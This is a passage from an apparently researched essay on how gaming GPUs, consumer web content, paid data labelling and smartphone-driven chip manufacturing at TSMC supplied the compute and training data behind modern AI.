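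The reported speed-ups should also be discounted somewhat. Lee and colleagues at Intel, Nvidia's rival, argued in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010) that many comparisons set a carefully tuned GPU program against a poorly tuned CPU one. When they tuned both, Nvidia's GTX 280 was on average only 2.5 times faster than an Intel chip on 14 kinds of calculation. Intel had an interest in showing a small gap, but its point about tuning is fair and applies to figures like 70-fold.

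In 2012, Google researchers trained a network with a billion weights on 1,000 machines. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) describes how Coates and colleagues, at Stanford and Nvidia, trained a network of that size in a couple of days on three machines, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards. A researcher with a modest grant could buy three machines, while few outside the largest companies had a thousand in 2012.

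In 2012, there were far more GPUs in the world than neural network researchers were using. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had announced that its next supercomputer, Titan, would contain 18,000 Tesla GPUs, while AlexNet was trained on two. No neural network program of the time could have used all of Titan, and the laboratory planned to use it for other work. Still, this gap helps explain how the compute used in the largest training runs could grow so much faster than chips improved after 2012.

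### Where a gaming card fell short

The GTX 580 could do the arithmetic for a network larger than AlexNet but did not have enough memory to store one. The standard version had 1.5 gigabytes, which was enough for the games of 2010, and the Toronto group used a version with 3 gigabytes. To draw a game, a card stores the surface patterns of a scene and a few finished frames. To train a neural network, it has to store all the weights and the intermediate results for every image in the batch, which the second half of each training step uses again.

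Krizhevsky and his co-authors therefore cut the network in two and put half of each layer on each card. Exchanging data between the cards took time, so they let the halves communicate only at certain layers. The split network made 1.2 percentage points fewer errors, by the five-guesses measure, than a smaller one that fitted on a single card. They split the network because of the cards' limited memory, not because the split suited photographs. Two years later, Krizhevsky used an undivided version in work on better ways to spread training over several GPUs.

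Raina and colleagues had run into the same limit earlier. The GTX 280 had 1 gigabyte of memory, and copying data to it from the computer's main memory was slow compared with the card's arithmetic. They kept all the weights on the card throughout training and copied the examples over in large blocks. At 4 bytes each, 100 million weights took up 400 megabytes.

Nvidia sold Tesla cards with 6 gigabytes of memory, at several times the price of a GTX 580. Scientists who needed the memory could pay for it out of a laboratory budget, but gamers would not have paid for it, so the cheap version of the chip came with the amount of memory that suited games. Researchers could work around this limit with some ingenuity. Converting a gaming product for research took that work as well as the years Nvidia put into CUDA.

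### Public research and private volume

Bill Dally and Pat Hanrahan trace the GPU to three decades of government-funded research. Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist and co-wrote the 2021 history, and Hanrahan is a Stanford professor who shared the 2019 Turing Award for work on computer graphics. Because both took part in that research, their claim deserves weight but also some caution. The same is true of Huang's account when he calls Nvidia "the house that GeForce built".

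CUDA grew partly out of government-funded academic research. In the late 1990s Dally's group at Stanford used DARPA money to design Imagine, a chip that applied small programs to long streams of data. Hanrahan's student Ian Buck and colleagues then brought the idea to ordinary graphics cards in *Brook for GPUs* (2004). Brook let programmers describe a calculation as streams and small programs, then translated it into shaders for the cards. Its sponsors included DARPA and several chip companies. Buck went to work for Nvidia and led the development of CUDA. Huang says that people working on stream processors discovered Nvidia's chips once the shaders had standard 32-bit numbers.

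The Stanford work did not produce a cheap chip. Dally helped found Stream Processors in 2004 to sell products based on Imagine, but the company closed in 2009. Its failure is weak evidence by itself, since a recession is a bad time for any young chip company, but it resembles that of the Connection Machine, another parallel computer that had DARPA's support and too few customers. By contrast, Nvidia spent about as much on research in fiscal 2012 alone as DARPA's Strategic Computing Program had spent in ten years, before adjusting for inflation.

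Public money paid for much of the research on how to program such a chip and for training some of the people who did it, while gamers paid to have the chip redesigned every year or two and made in millions. Some ideas also came from the commercial side. Programmable shading owes a good deal to film animation and to game developers' demand for new effects. Governments also bought finished chips for supercomputers, but Tesla card sales to all customers made up about 2.5% of Nvidia's revenue.

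Production also needs continued funding, while published ideas remain available without it. Anyone could still have read the Brook paper in 2006 if DARPA had ended its support in 2004, but Nvidia would have had no GeForce 8800 to put CUDA on if gamers had stopped buying cards in 2004.

### How fast GPUs improved

Price-performance is usually calculated from a chip's peak speed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart based on Epoch AI's data, divides peak speed on 32-bit numbers by the purchase price adjusted to 2024 dollars. It leaves out electricity and cooling, and real programs never reach the peak, but these simplifications are reasonable for comparing one year's cards with another's.

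Epoch AI's older study covered 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The GPU rental company Hyperbolic reports the study's main results as doubling times, and the yearly rates below are calculated from those.

| GPUs compared | Doubling time | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 470 models | 2.46 years | 1.33 times |
| Models common in machine learning research | 2.07 years | 1.40 times |
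| Best value on sale at each date | 2.95 years | 1.26 times |

Ponce's *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* gives a faster rate for the best-value cards. It charts 51 GPUs, also from Epoch AI's data. The best rose from roughly 500 million calculations per second per dollar in 2008 to over 50 billion in 2022, a 100-fold gain, or about 1.39 times a year. The steepest gains came after 2017. Both datasets include years in which buyers other than gamers had become important, so the pace while games alone were paying may have been somewhat below the average. About 1.3 times a year is a fair figure for that period.

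At that pace, a dollar bought about five times as much computation in 2012, when AlexNet appeared, as in 2006, when the GeForce 8800 was released. Ordinary computers had improved faster in the 1990s, when by Moravec's estimate their speed doubled every 12 to 18 months. Much of AI's gain from games therefore came in a single jump, when researchers moved their programs from CPUs to GPUs, which had been improving for years without their involvement.

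Recent estimates for AI chips show performance per dollar improving by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4 a year, practically the same rate as in the older study. The comparison is loose because the older study covered cards sold to the public at list prices. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, for example, covers 24 chips, beginning with Nvidia's A100 and including processors from Google, Amazon and Huawei, and almost all of them are data-centre products rather than gaming cards. Modern AI training also uses numbers shorter than 32 bits, which run faster, so a measure based on 32-bit arithmetic understates developers' gains.

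The pace of improvement in price-performance has changed little, even though spending on the chips has grown enormously and games have become a small part of Nvidia's sales. One reason is that Nvidia now keeps more of the price. Its gross margin rose from 51.4% in fiscal 2012 to about 75% in fiscal 2025, so it went from charging about twice what its products cost to make to about four times. Without that change, price-performance would have improved by roughly another 5% a year. Another likely reason is that smaller transistors have become harder and more expensive to make, so keeping up the same rate takes more research money.

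The gaming years count against the rule in the earlier toy example that the rate of improvement falls in proportion to sales. Nvidia's GPUs improved about 1.3 times a year when its total revenue was around $4 billion, so improvement need not nearly stop if the market returns to that size. But gamers did not pay for all of that progress, because Nvidia relied on TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry whose production lines also served makers of phones and many other products. If the next generation of factories costs far more than the last, gamers' money will buy less improvement than it did in 2012.

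Performance per dollar grew 1.33 times a year, so a five-year-old card did about a quarter of the work of a new card at the same price. A stockpile of 2007 cards would therefore have been a poor start for researchers in 2012. Software stayed useful longer because Nvidia kept CUDA compatible from one generation of cards to the next. A program that a student wrote for the GeForce 8800 could run faster on the cards that trained AlexNet.

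## The consumer web and training data

The graphics cards used to train AlexNet were made for video games, and its 1.2 million labelled photographs came indirectly from people sharing pictures with one another. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) noted that users had already put more than 3 billion photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr and a similar number of clips on YouTube. Users bought their own cameras, and the sites paid for storage with advertising and subscriptions. AI researchers accounted for almost none of the demand for these sites.

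Copying what people have posted also costs researchers very little. They run a crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows the links on them, and pay only for bandwidth and storage. Commissioning the same amount of writing would be prohibitively expensive. *Will we run out of data?*, an Epoch AI study (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, rewritten 2024), estimates that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, the same order of magnitude as the largest public archive of web pages. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

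### How ImageNet was built

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton University, and her students started around 2007. Its builders needed categories, pictures and labels, and found most of these ready-made.

The categories came from WordNet, a database in which linguists and psychologists had grouped English words by meaning and arranged them in a hierarchy. "Crane" has separate entries for the bird and the machine, and a German shepherd comes under dogs, which come under mammals. WordNet had about 80,000 noun entries, and Li's group aimed to find 500 to 1,000 good pictures per entry for most of them.

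To find pictures, Deng and his co-authors searched several image search engines for each entry's synonyms. Flickr was a frequent source, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). Each search returned only a few hundred to a thousand results, so they also ran searches with the name of a broader category added ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

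People therefore had to look at every picture. In *Where have we been?*, a talk on the project's history, Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng (2017) recall that they first thought of paying students. They assumed 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates in each, three checks per picture and a speed of two pictures a second. That makes 40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds, or 19 years of nonstop work. They also considered letting a program make the first selection, but the collection could then be no better than the best program of the time.

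ImageNet's pictures were labeled through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small tasks and pay strangers to do them. Amazon opened it to the public in 2005, and the idea came from its own need to find duplicate product pages. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries worked on ImageNet between 2007 and 2010. Each worker saw the definition of an object and a set of pictures, and marked the pictures that contained it.

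Workers made mistakes and disagreed about difficult categories, so several people voted on each picture. At least ten voted on each picture in a first sample from every category, and Deng's group used those votes to decide how much agreement to require for the rest. Three votes in favour and none against meant a 99% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only a 90% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Independent checkers went through 80 categories and found 99.7% of the labels correct. That test was fairly lenient, though, because the workers had only confirmed or rejected a proposed label, and nobody asked whether another would have fitted better.

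ImageNet had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories when it was first presented in 2009. It grew to 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, according to *Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata* (2018). The annual contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 of those categories.

Most of these pictures must have gone online in the 2000s, when neural networks had few followers, so this input did accumulate while the field was stalled. But the pictures were useless for training until people labelled them, which took three years and a paid workforce larger than the population of many towns. The labelling was affordable only because Amazon had already built a marketplace for such work.

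### Text that needs no labels

Training data for language models is cheaper because nobody has to label it. A model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and the text itself contains the right answer.

The main source of web training data is Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and publishes each scan for free. The 71 scans from January 2019 to August 2026 captured an average of 2.74 billion pages each, and 58% of the captures yielded at least 500 characters of running text (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*). Developers then remove menus, duplicates and junk. In one experiment cited by Villalobos and colleagues, a model did best when trained on about a tenth of the raw text.

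Other sources come with some quality control, done by their users for their own reasons. Wikipedia's volunteers correct one another's articles. For its earlier model GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, so Reddit's voters did unpaid the kind of work that Mechanical Turk workers had done for small sums. Programmers publish code on GitHub to share it and work on it together. For Codex, a 2021 programming model, OpenAI gathered Python files from 54 million public GitHub projects.

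OpenAI published the make-up of the training data for GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, in its 2020 paper on the model.

| Source | Size in billions of tokens | Share of training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 410 | 60% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 19 | 22% |
| Two collections of books | 67 | 16% |
| English Wikipedia | 3 | 3% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. They differ from the sizes because OpenAI drew more often on the sources it thought better. It trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, going through Wikipedia about three times and through less than half of the Common Crawl text once. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) state in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that Common Crawl made up over 80% of the data for GPT-3 and for Meta's first Llama model. For GPT-3, that is true of the size of the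 collection (410 of 499 billion tokens), but not of the tokens used in training.

Developers have since disclosed much less than the table shows, and even then OpenAI did not say which books it had used. OpenAI and Google have not reported even the size of the training data for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and his co-authors estimate it from the training compute, using a rule of thumb that multiplies the number of operations by 20/6 and takes the square root to get the best number of tokens. For a run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that gives about 13 trillion tokens. Meta did give a total for Llama 3 (the 15 trillion tokens mentioned earlier), but described the sources only as publicly available.

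### How much public text there is

The best-known estimate of the stock of web text starts from Google's index, which Villalobos and colleagues put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 250 billion × 7,000 / 4 = 440 trillion tokens. Simulating the uncertainty in each of these numbers gives the published median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion tokens.

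Villalobos and colleagues judge that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed. But a model can usefully train on the same text several times, which they count as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable and repeated training triples its value, the effective stock is 306 trillion tokens, close to their estimate of around 300 trillion.

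The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that pace would take them to 10 × 2.4<sup>4</sup> = 332 trillion. This is why the study's median date for using up the stock is 2028, within a range of 2026 to 2032. The date is about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on more text, which makes the models cheaper to run.

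Such dates have changed before. In November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expected in *Will we run out of ML data?* that high-quality text would run out before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than collections chosen by hand, which made the distinction between high- and low-quality text much less meaningful. Outsiders cannot tell how close the largest developers now are to running out of text, because those developers do not publish what they use.

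The estimate also covers only public text written by people. The same study estimates that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens of text, and private messages about as many. Using all of it would be a grave breach of privacy and, because demand grows so fast, would postpone the limit by only a year and a half. The study predicts that developers will get round the limit in other ways, such as using data generated by models.

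### Sites that shut out crawlers

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. The convention dates from the 1990s and compliance is voluntary, but studies cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in 2025 that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Before ChatGPT, most owners had little reason to exclude AI developers in particular.

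In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly this changed. From three public training sets derived from Common Crawl, they selected about 4,000 of the sites that supplied the most text and 10,000 others at random. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to get monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt fully excluded at least one of the main AI or archive crawlers.

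By this measure, about 1% of the text in the three sets was restricted in mid-2023, and 5% to 7% was restricted by April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. It rose most for news sites, from 3% of their text to nearly 45%. Terms of service limited the use of 45% to 55% of all the text, though most crawlers ignore them in practice. The team forecast that robots.txt files would restrict another 2 to 4 percentage points of the text by April 2025.

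Later counts use different measures, so they cannot confirm that forecast exactly, but they show that the restrictions lasted and spread.

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | text in the three training sets | 5–7% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | text from the largest sites in those sets | 20–33% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | August–September 2025 | the million most visited sites, blocking OpenAI's training crawler | 10.6% |
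| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | August–September 2025 | the thousand most visited sites, blocking the same crawler | 25.2% |

Newspapers are still the sites most likely to block AI crawlers. In Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), 64% of newspaper sites name at least one AI crawler in a blocking rule. Zyte sells web-scraping services, so it has an interest in the subject, but its figure is consistent with the others. Site owners block OpenAI more than its competitors, probably because it is better known. In Longpre's sample of large sites, owners excluded OpenAI from 25.9% of the text and Meta from 4.1%.

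It's harder to say how much damage the blocks have done, but so far they seem to have changed the mixture of text more than its average quality. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had a model rate samples of FineWeb, a cleaned English version of Common Crawl, for educational value. The share of text with a good rating rose slightly, from 8.3% on average before 2022 to 9.7% since. Of the news outlets that a media-rating site scores high for factual reporting, 55% block OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 4% of those it scores low. The high scorers' share of FineWeb fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025.

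Restrictions on crawling also mostly affect new text. More than 20% of the pre-2024 text in the educational part of FineWeb comes from sites that now exclude Common Crawl. Common Crawl copied those pages while they were open, and developers who have the old copies can keep using them.

Some site owners block most crawlers but admit those of a company that pays. By 2025 the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several others admitted OpenAI's crawlers but blocked its competitors'. Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for programmers, signed a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, and Google licensed Reddit's posts the same year. Fortune (2024) described OpenAI and Google as racing to secure good sources of data and sometimes paying for them. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers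 for each page.

Meanwhile, crawling has kept growing. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* shows that OpenAI's training crawler rose from 4.7% of all AI and search crawling in July 2024 to 11.7% a year later.

### Pages written by machines

A growing share of the text that crawlers collect was not written by humans. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from the 71 Common Crawl scans and ran programs on them that detect text written or revised by AI. These programs sometimes flag human writing and sometimes miss AI text. The team estimated the first error rate from pages collected before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, and the second from test sets whose authorship was known.

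An estimated 24% of pages with enough text to judge contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. The estimate counts a page that someone only polished with a chatbot the same as one with no human author, so it overstates how much text is written entirely by AI.

The share differs greatly between parts of the web:

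| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| The few hundred most linked-to sites | 11.6% |
| The least linked-to sites (90% of all sites) | 27.5% |

Developers can still find text written mostly by humans if they favour well-known sites, universities and governments, but well-known sites also block crawlers most often.

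Growth in the AI share of the web may level off. Visokay and colleagues cite the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles rose steeply and then stayed roughly constant from early 2025 to early 2026. The share across the whole web can keep growing after that, because old pages stay online and the web as a whole takes years to reflect what people publish now.

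Researchers disagree about whether machine-written text harms the models trained on it. In experiments where each model learned only from the previous one's output, the text became increasingly bland and unrealistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem, and developers can filter what they collect. Generated data has worked very well in fields such as mathematics, programming and board games, where a program can check the answer. Unlabelled chatbot articles on business websites have not been checked this way.

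### Fewer questions in public

People also write less on some of the sites where AI developers used to find good text. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to research summarised in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). Stack Overflow's archive was valuable because it paired questions with answers that other programmers had voted on. The first Llama and The Pile, an open training set, both drew on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow.

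*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of questions declined. The researchers used an AI system to sort by difficulty 54,600 questions about the programming language Python, posted between 2020 and 2025. The share of basic questions fell from a third before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in easy questions came almost entirely in popular subjects, where the archive was already large.

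This is a smaller loss for AI developers than the fall in numbers suggests, because one more question about Python loops teaches a model very little. The remaining questions are harder and better documented, and programmers still ask about new subjects on the site. The share of tags for OpenAI's API rose from 0.008% to 0.15%. But beginners will now probably take their questions about future tools to a chatbot, and the answers will stay in private logs.

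The decline is not universal. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares Reddit communities where people ask for information with control groups. Its confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 3.4%, far smaller than Stack Overflow's 25%. Stack Overflow may be an extreme case, because programmers took up chatbots early and their questions often have one right answer.

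### Data made to order

Web text has never closely matched what people use AI companies' products for. Longpre's team compared the contents of large websites used for training with a sample of ChatGPT conversations. News made up nearly 40% of the text from the largest sites in one training set but featured in fewer than 1% of the conversations. In more than 30% of the conversations, users asked for stories, role-play or poems, which are scarce in the web data.

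Developers now pay people to produce some of the missing data. Specialists such as doctors, lawyers and programmers write example answers or grade a model's answers, whereas ImageNet's workers only had to recognise things like cats. Mercor, which recruits such specialists for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day.

Developers also commission training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task and a program checks whether it succeeded. An environment might be a copy of an online shop or a software project with a known fault. The model learns from its own attempts, so one environment can yield a great deal of data. The technology publication The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year.

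AI accounts for practically 100% of demand for this work. If AI companies stopped buying, the specialists would go back to their clinics and offices, much as the Lisp programmers moved to C++. The finished environments would survive, but nobody else would have a reason to build more. A copy of a 2026 online shop would be outdated for training a model in 2031.

### The web during a slowdown

If AI research stalled, most people would go on posting, and the text already collected would still be usable. Villalobos and his co-authors expect the stock of public text to grow by between 0% and 10% a year. Growth is slow because old pages disappear while new ones arrive; estimates of the share of links that go dead each year run from 2% to 16%. After a five-year stall, the stock would be at most 1.6 times as large. Training sets, which were growing 2.4-fold a year, used to grow by that much in about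 six months.

A different kind of gap existed even without a stall, because in 2024 the effective stock of text was about 20 times the size of Llama 3's training set. Any text still unused when a stall began would remain available at the end if developers or Common Crawl had kept copies. The overhang in text would therefore depend mainly on when the stall began. A stall starting in 2024 would have left plenty of unused text, but one starting in 2028 might leave almost none.

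Those growth rates describe human text. The share of pages containing AI writing has recently risen by 8 percentage points a year, nearly as much as the highest estimate of the web's total growth, so purely human text may hardly be growing at all. Neither a stall in research nor a legal cap on training would change this, because people could keep writing with existing models. A collapse in spending might change it if it ended cheap chatbots. AI still accounts for a negligible share of demand for the public web, but the web is no longer independent of AI, because chatbots now affect what people write there and whether they write in public at all.

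Site owners began to exclude AI crawlers only after OpenAI announced one in the summer of 2023, and some might lose interest in doing so if AI companies stopped crawling. But an owner has to edit a file to lift a ban, so most bans would probably remain even after the dispute ended. Publishers that relied partly on licence fees would lose that income in a slump and might later accept less for their archives.

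People are also writing more text than the figures for the open web suggest. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people put between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens online in 2024 alone, including text on closed platforms and in messages. Five years at that rate would produce between 900 trillion and 2,500 trillion tokens, several times the effective stock of public text. Most of it would be held by companies like Meta that run both the platforms and an AI laboratory. After a stall in AI research, such a company could have far more text than its competitors, if its users and the law let it use private posts and messages.

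A model trained only on old copies of the web would have no information about the years since they were made. A developer would mainly want newspapers from those years, but publishers of reliable news have blocked crawlers most thoroughly.

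## Smartphones and the chip factories

Many of the people who filled the web with photographs and posts did so on smartphones, and their phone purchases also paid for much of the equipment that makes AI chips. In the early 2020s, most AI laboratories relied on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. TSMC made both with manufacturing processes it had already used for phone processors for about two years.

### What a foundry sells

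A foundry makes its customers' chips by building up circuits in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across, and then cutting the wafer into separate chips. Each layer needs a mask, a kind of stencil for the circuit pattern, and a full set of masks for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars. TSMC lets several customers share one trial wafer and split the cost of the masks, so a small company can test its first design without paying for a full set.

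The Taiwanese government and private investors founded TSMC in 1987. In 2019 it made 10,761 different products for 499 customers. This variety helps keep its factories busy, because demand from one industry often rises when demand from another falls. That matters because a factory costs nearly as much when idle as when busy.

A manufacturing process is the full set of steps for making transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's arithmetic, at a given size. Foundries name each generation after a length, such as 7, 5 or 3 nanometres (billionths of a metre), though the number no longer matches any part of the chip. Each new generation fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power per calculation.

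Each new chip process also costs more than the last. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Wendell Huang put the company's spending over five years at $167 billion on factories and equipment and $30 billion on research. He said the same amount of capacity costs substantially more to build for 2 nanometres than for 3. A new process is less profitable than older ones at first. Chief executive C.C. Wei warned in TSMC's *Q1 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022) that it would be harder for 3 nanometres than for earlier generations to reach the company's average profit margin within seven or eight quarters. In January 2026, more than three years after 3-nanometre production started, TSMC expected it to reach that margin sometime that year.

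Such an investment pays off only if somebody places very large orders from the start. Suppose a phone company wants 100 million processors of 1 square centimetre each, and an AI company wants half a million chips of 8 square centimetres each, which would have been a very large order in 2020. A wafer has room for about 600 of the small chips or 65 of the large ones. Defects ruin some of the chips, and a standard approximation for the fraction that work is e<sup>−AD</sup>, where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per square centimetre.

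| | Phone chip (1 cm²) | AI chip (8 cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips on a young process (D = 0.3) | 74% | 9% |
| Working chips on a mature process (D = 0.1) | 90% | 45% |

The phone company can start on the young process and needs about 225,000 wafers. The AI company is better off waiting for the mature process, when it needs about 17,000. TSMC's largest factories can each handle more than 100,000 wafers a month, so the AI order would occupy one of them for less than a week.

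Volume is probably the more important of these two differences. An AI chip that sells for $10,000 or more can cover the cost of many faulty ones, and designers can switch off a faulty part of a chip and sell the rest. But 17,000 wafers would not fill a factory, whatever the chips sold for. Wei told investors in 2022 that TSMC builds capacity based on its customers' long-term demand, not on speculation. By then, some customers had signed agreements and paid in advance to reserve capacity.

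### Phones first, AI chips later

Apple's A12 was the first 7-nanometre phone chip that people could buy. Huawei had announced its own a month earlier, but its phones were to come later, according to Engadget's *Apple's A12 Bionic is the first 7-nanometer smartphone chip* (2018). Both companies worked with TSMC. Synced's *AI Chip Duel Apple A12 Bionic vs Huawei Kirin 980* (2018) gives 21 September 2018 as the new iPhones' sale date. Apple was also first, or level with Huawei, in the next two generations.

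| TSMC process | Phone chip | On sale | Large AI chip | Available | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | Apple A12 (iPhone XS) | September 2018 | Nvidia A100 | May 2020 | 20 months |
| 5 nm | Apple A14 (iPhone 12) | October 2020 | Nvidia H100 | October 2022 | 24 months |
| 3 nm | Apple A17 Pro (iPhone 15 Pro) | September 2023 | AMD MI350 series | June 2025 | 21 months |

Before the A100, AMD released a smaller 7-nanometre data-centre chip in late 2018, and Huawei released one for training neural networks in August 2019. The delay to those chips was only 2 and 11 months. But neither sold on a scale close to the A100's, so the table is a better guide to when AI became a serious customer for each process.

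TSMC's 7-nanometre process brought in NT$82 billion (New Taiwan dollars) in 2018 and NT$250 billion in 2019, according to TSMC, or roughly $11 billion in total before Nvidia announced the A100. Makers of PC processors bought some of those wafers. Early sales of the 5-nanometre process depended more clearly on phones. The process supplied 20% of wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2020, when the iPhone 12 went on sale. TSMC (2021) reported that smartphone revenue rose by 13% that quarter while revenue from high-performance computing fell by 14%. In late 2024 the newest process's share of sales again rose sharply, and Culpium's *TSMC Earnings Show AI Is Lifting All Boats* calls such a jump normal for iPhone season.

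By 2024, the second full year of 3-nanometre chip sales, TSMC said both smartphones and high-performance computing were driving demand for them. Nvidia still used a refined version of the 5-nanometre process for its new Blackwell AI chips.

AI designers could not use the phone version of a process without small changes. Phone companies want long battery life, while AI companies will use more power to get more speed. TSMC therefore offers variants of each process, and Nvidia had one adapted for the H100. The first variant TSMC designed mainly for high-performance computing was N4X, introduced in 2021 as the fastest member of the 5-nanometre family.

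### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Lithography prints the circuit pattern on the wafer. A machine projects the pattern from a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Until the late 2010s the best machines used 193-nanometre light. For the finest layers, factories had to split one pattern into several and print them in turn, which took time and added errors.

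Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so one exposure can often replace several at longer wavelengths. But it is very hard to work with. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine needs a vacuum inside and mirrors instead of lenses. The machine produces the light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of tin.

Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. American government laboratories worked on the technology in the 1990s with money from Intel and other chip companies. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to put about €1.4 billion into ASML's research on EUV and on machines for larger wafers, and also bought shares in ASML. At the time, the three companies' income came from PCs, servers, phones and memory.

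Phone makers were also the main early customers for the chips the machines made. TSMC says its improved 7-nanometre process of 2019 was the first to use EUV in high-volume production, and Huawei used it that year for a phone processor. Samsung was making phone chips with EUV in its own factories at about the same time and might dispute TSMC's claim. Huawei's AI training chip also used TSMC's process, but Huawei sold far more phones than AI chips.

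### When phones stopped being the largest business

TSMC breaks down its revenue by the type of product its chips go into. The shares below come from its annual filing for 2021 and its reports for the neighbouring years; those for 2018 are calculated from its revenue in New Taiwan dollars.

| Year | Smartphones | High-performance computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 45% | 33% |
| 2019 | 49% | 30% |
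| 2020 | 48% | 33% |
| 2021 | 44% | 37% |
| 2022 | 39% | 41% |

High-performance computing overtook smartphones as TSMC's largest business in the first quarter of 2022, by 41% to 40% of revenue, as Counterpoint Research noted at the time. SemiWiki (2022) had predicted in January that this would happen that year. Growth in the number of phones sold had already slowed.

AI explains little of the change. TSMC counts PCs, tablets, game consoles, servers and mobile-phone base stations as high-performance computing. Counterpoint thought Apple was probably the largest customer in that category in 2021, because it had begun to design the processors for its own computers. More than a year after the crossover, processors for AI servers still made up only about 6% of TSMC's revenue, according to Chen and Shen's *AI server chip demand to surge over next 5 years, says TSMC*, which reported on a July 2023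 call with investors. The share then rose quickly. Longport's *TSMC* puts AI accelerators at nearly 15% of revenue in 2024, on a slightly different definition, and TSMC gives a figure in the high teens for 2025.

### Memory built for graphics cards

A GPU can calculate only as fast as its memory delivers data. On graphics cards of the early 2010s, the memory chips sat around the GPU on a circuit board, and engineers raised the speed mainly by sending data faster down each wire, which used more power. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses many more wires and runs each one slowly. A circuit board has no room for that many wires, so designers stack the memory chips, connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, and place the stack right beside the GPU.

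KitGuru's *AMD started to work on HBM technology nearly a decade ago* dates the first work on HBM, a type of stacked memory, to 2006 or 2007, around the time that AMD bought the graphics company ATI. AMD and its partner SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, wanted an industry standard so that other companies would also make and use HBM. JEDEC, which sets memory standards, published one in 2013. A competing stacked-memory design never became a standard, which Daum's *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix* gives as a key reason it failed.

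Each first-generation memory stack had 1,024 data wires, each carrying 1 gigabit a second, for a total of 128 gigabytes a second. AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, a gaming card announced in June 2015, had four stacks and reached 512 gigabytes a second. An earlier AMD card had 512 wires, each five times as fast, and delivered 320 gigabytes a second. CDRinfo reported that the new memory also used half the power of the older kind.

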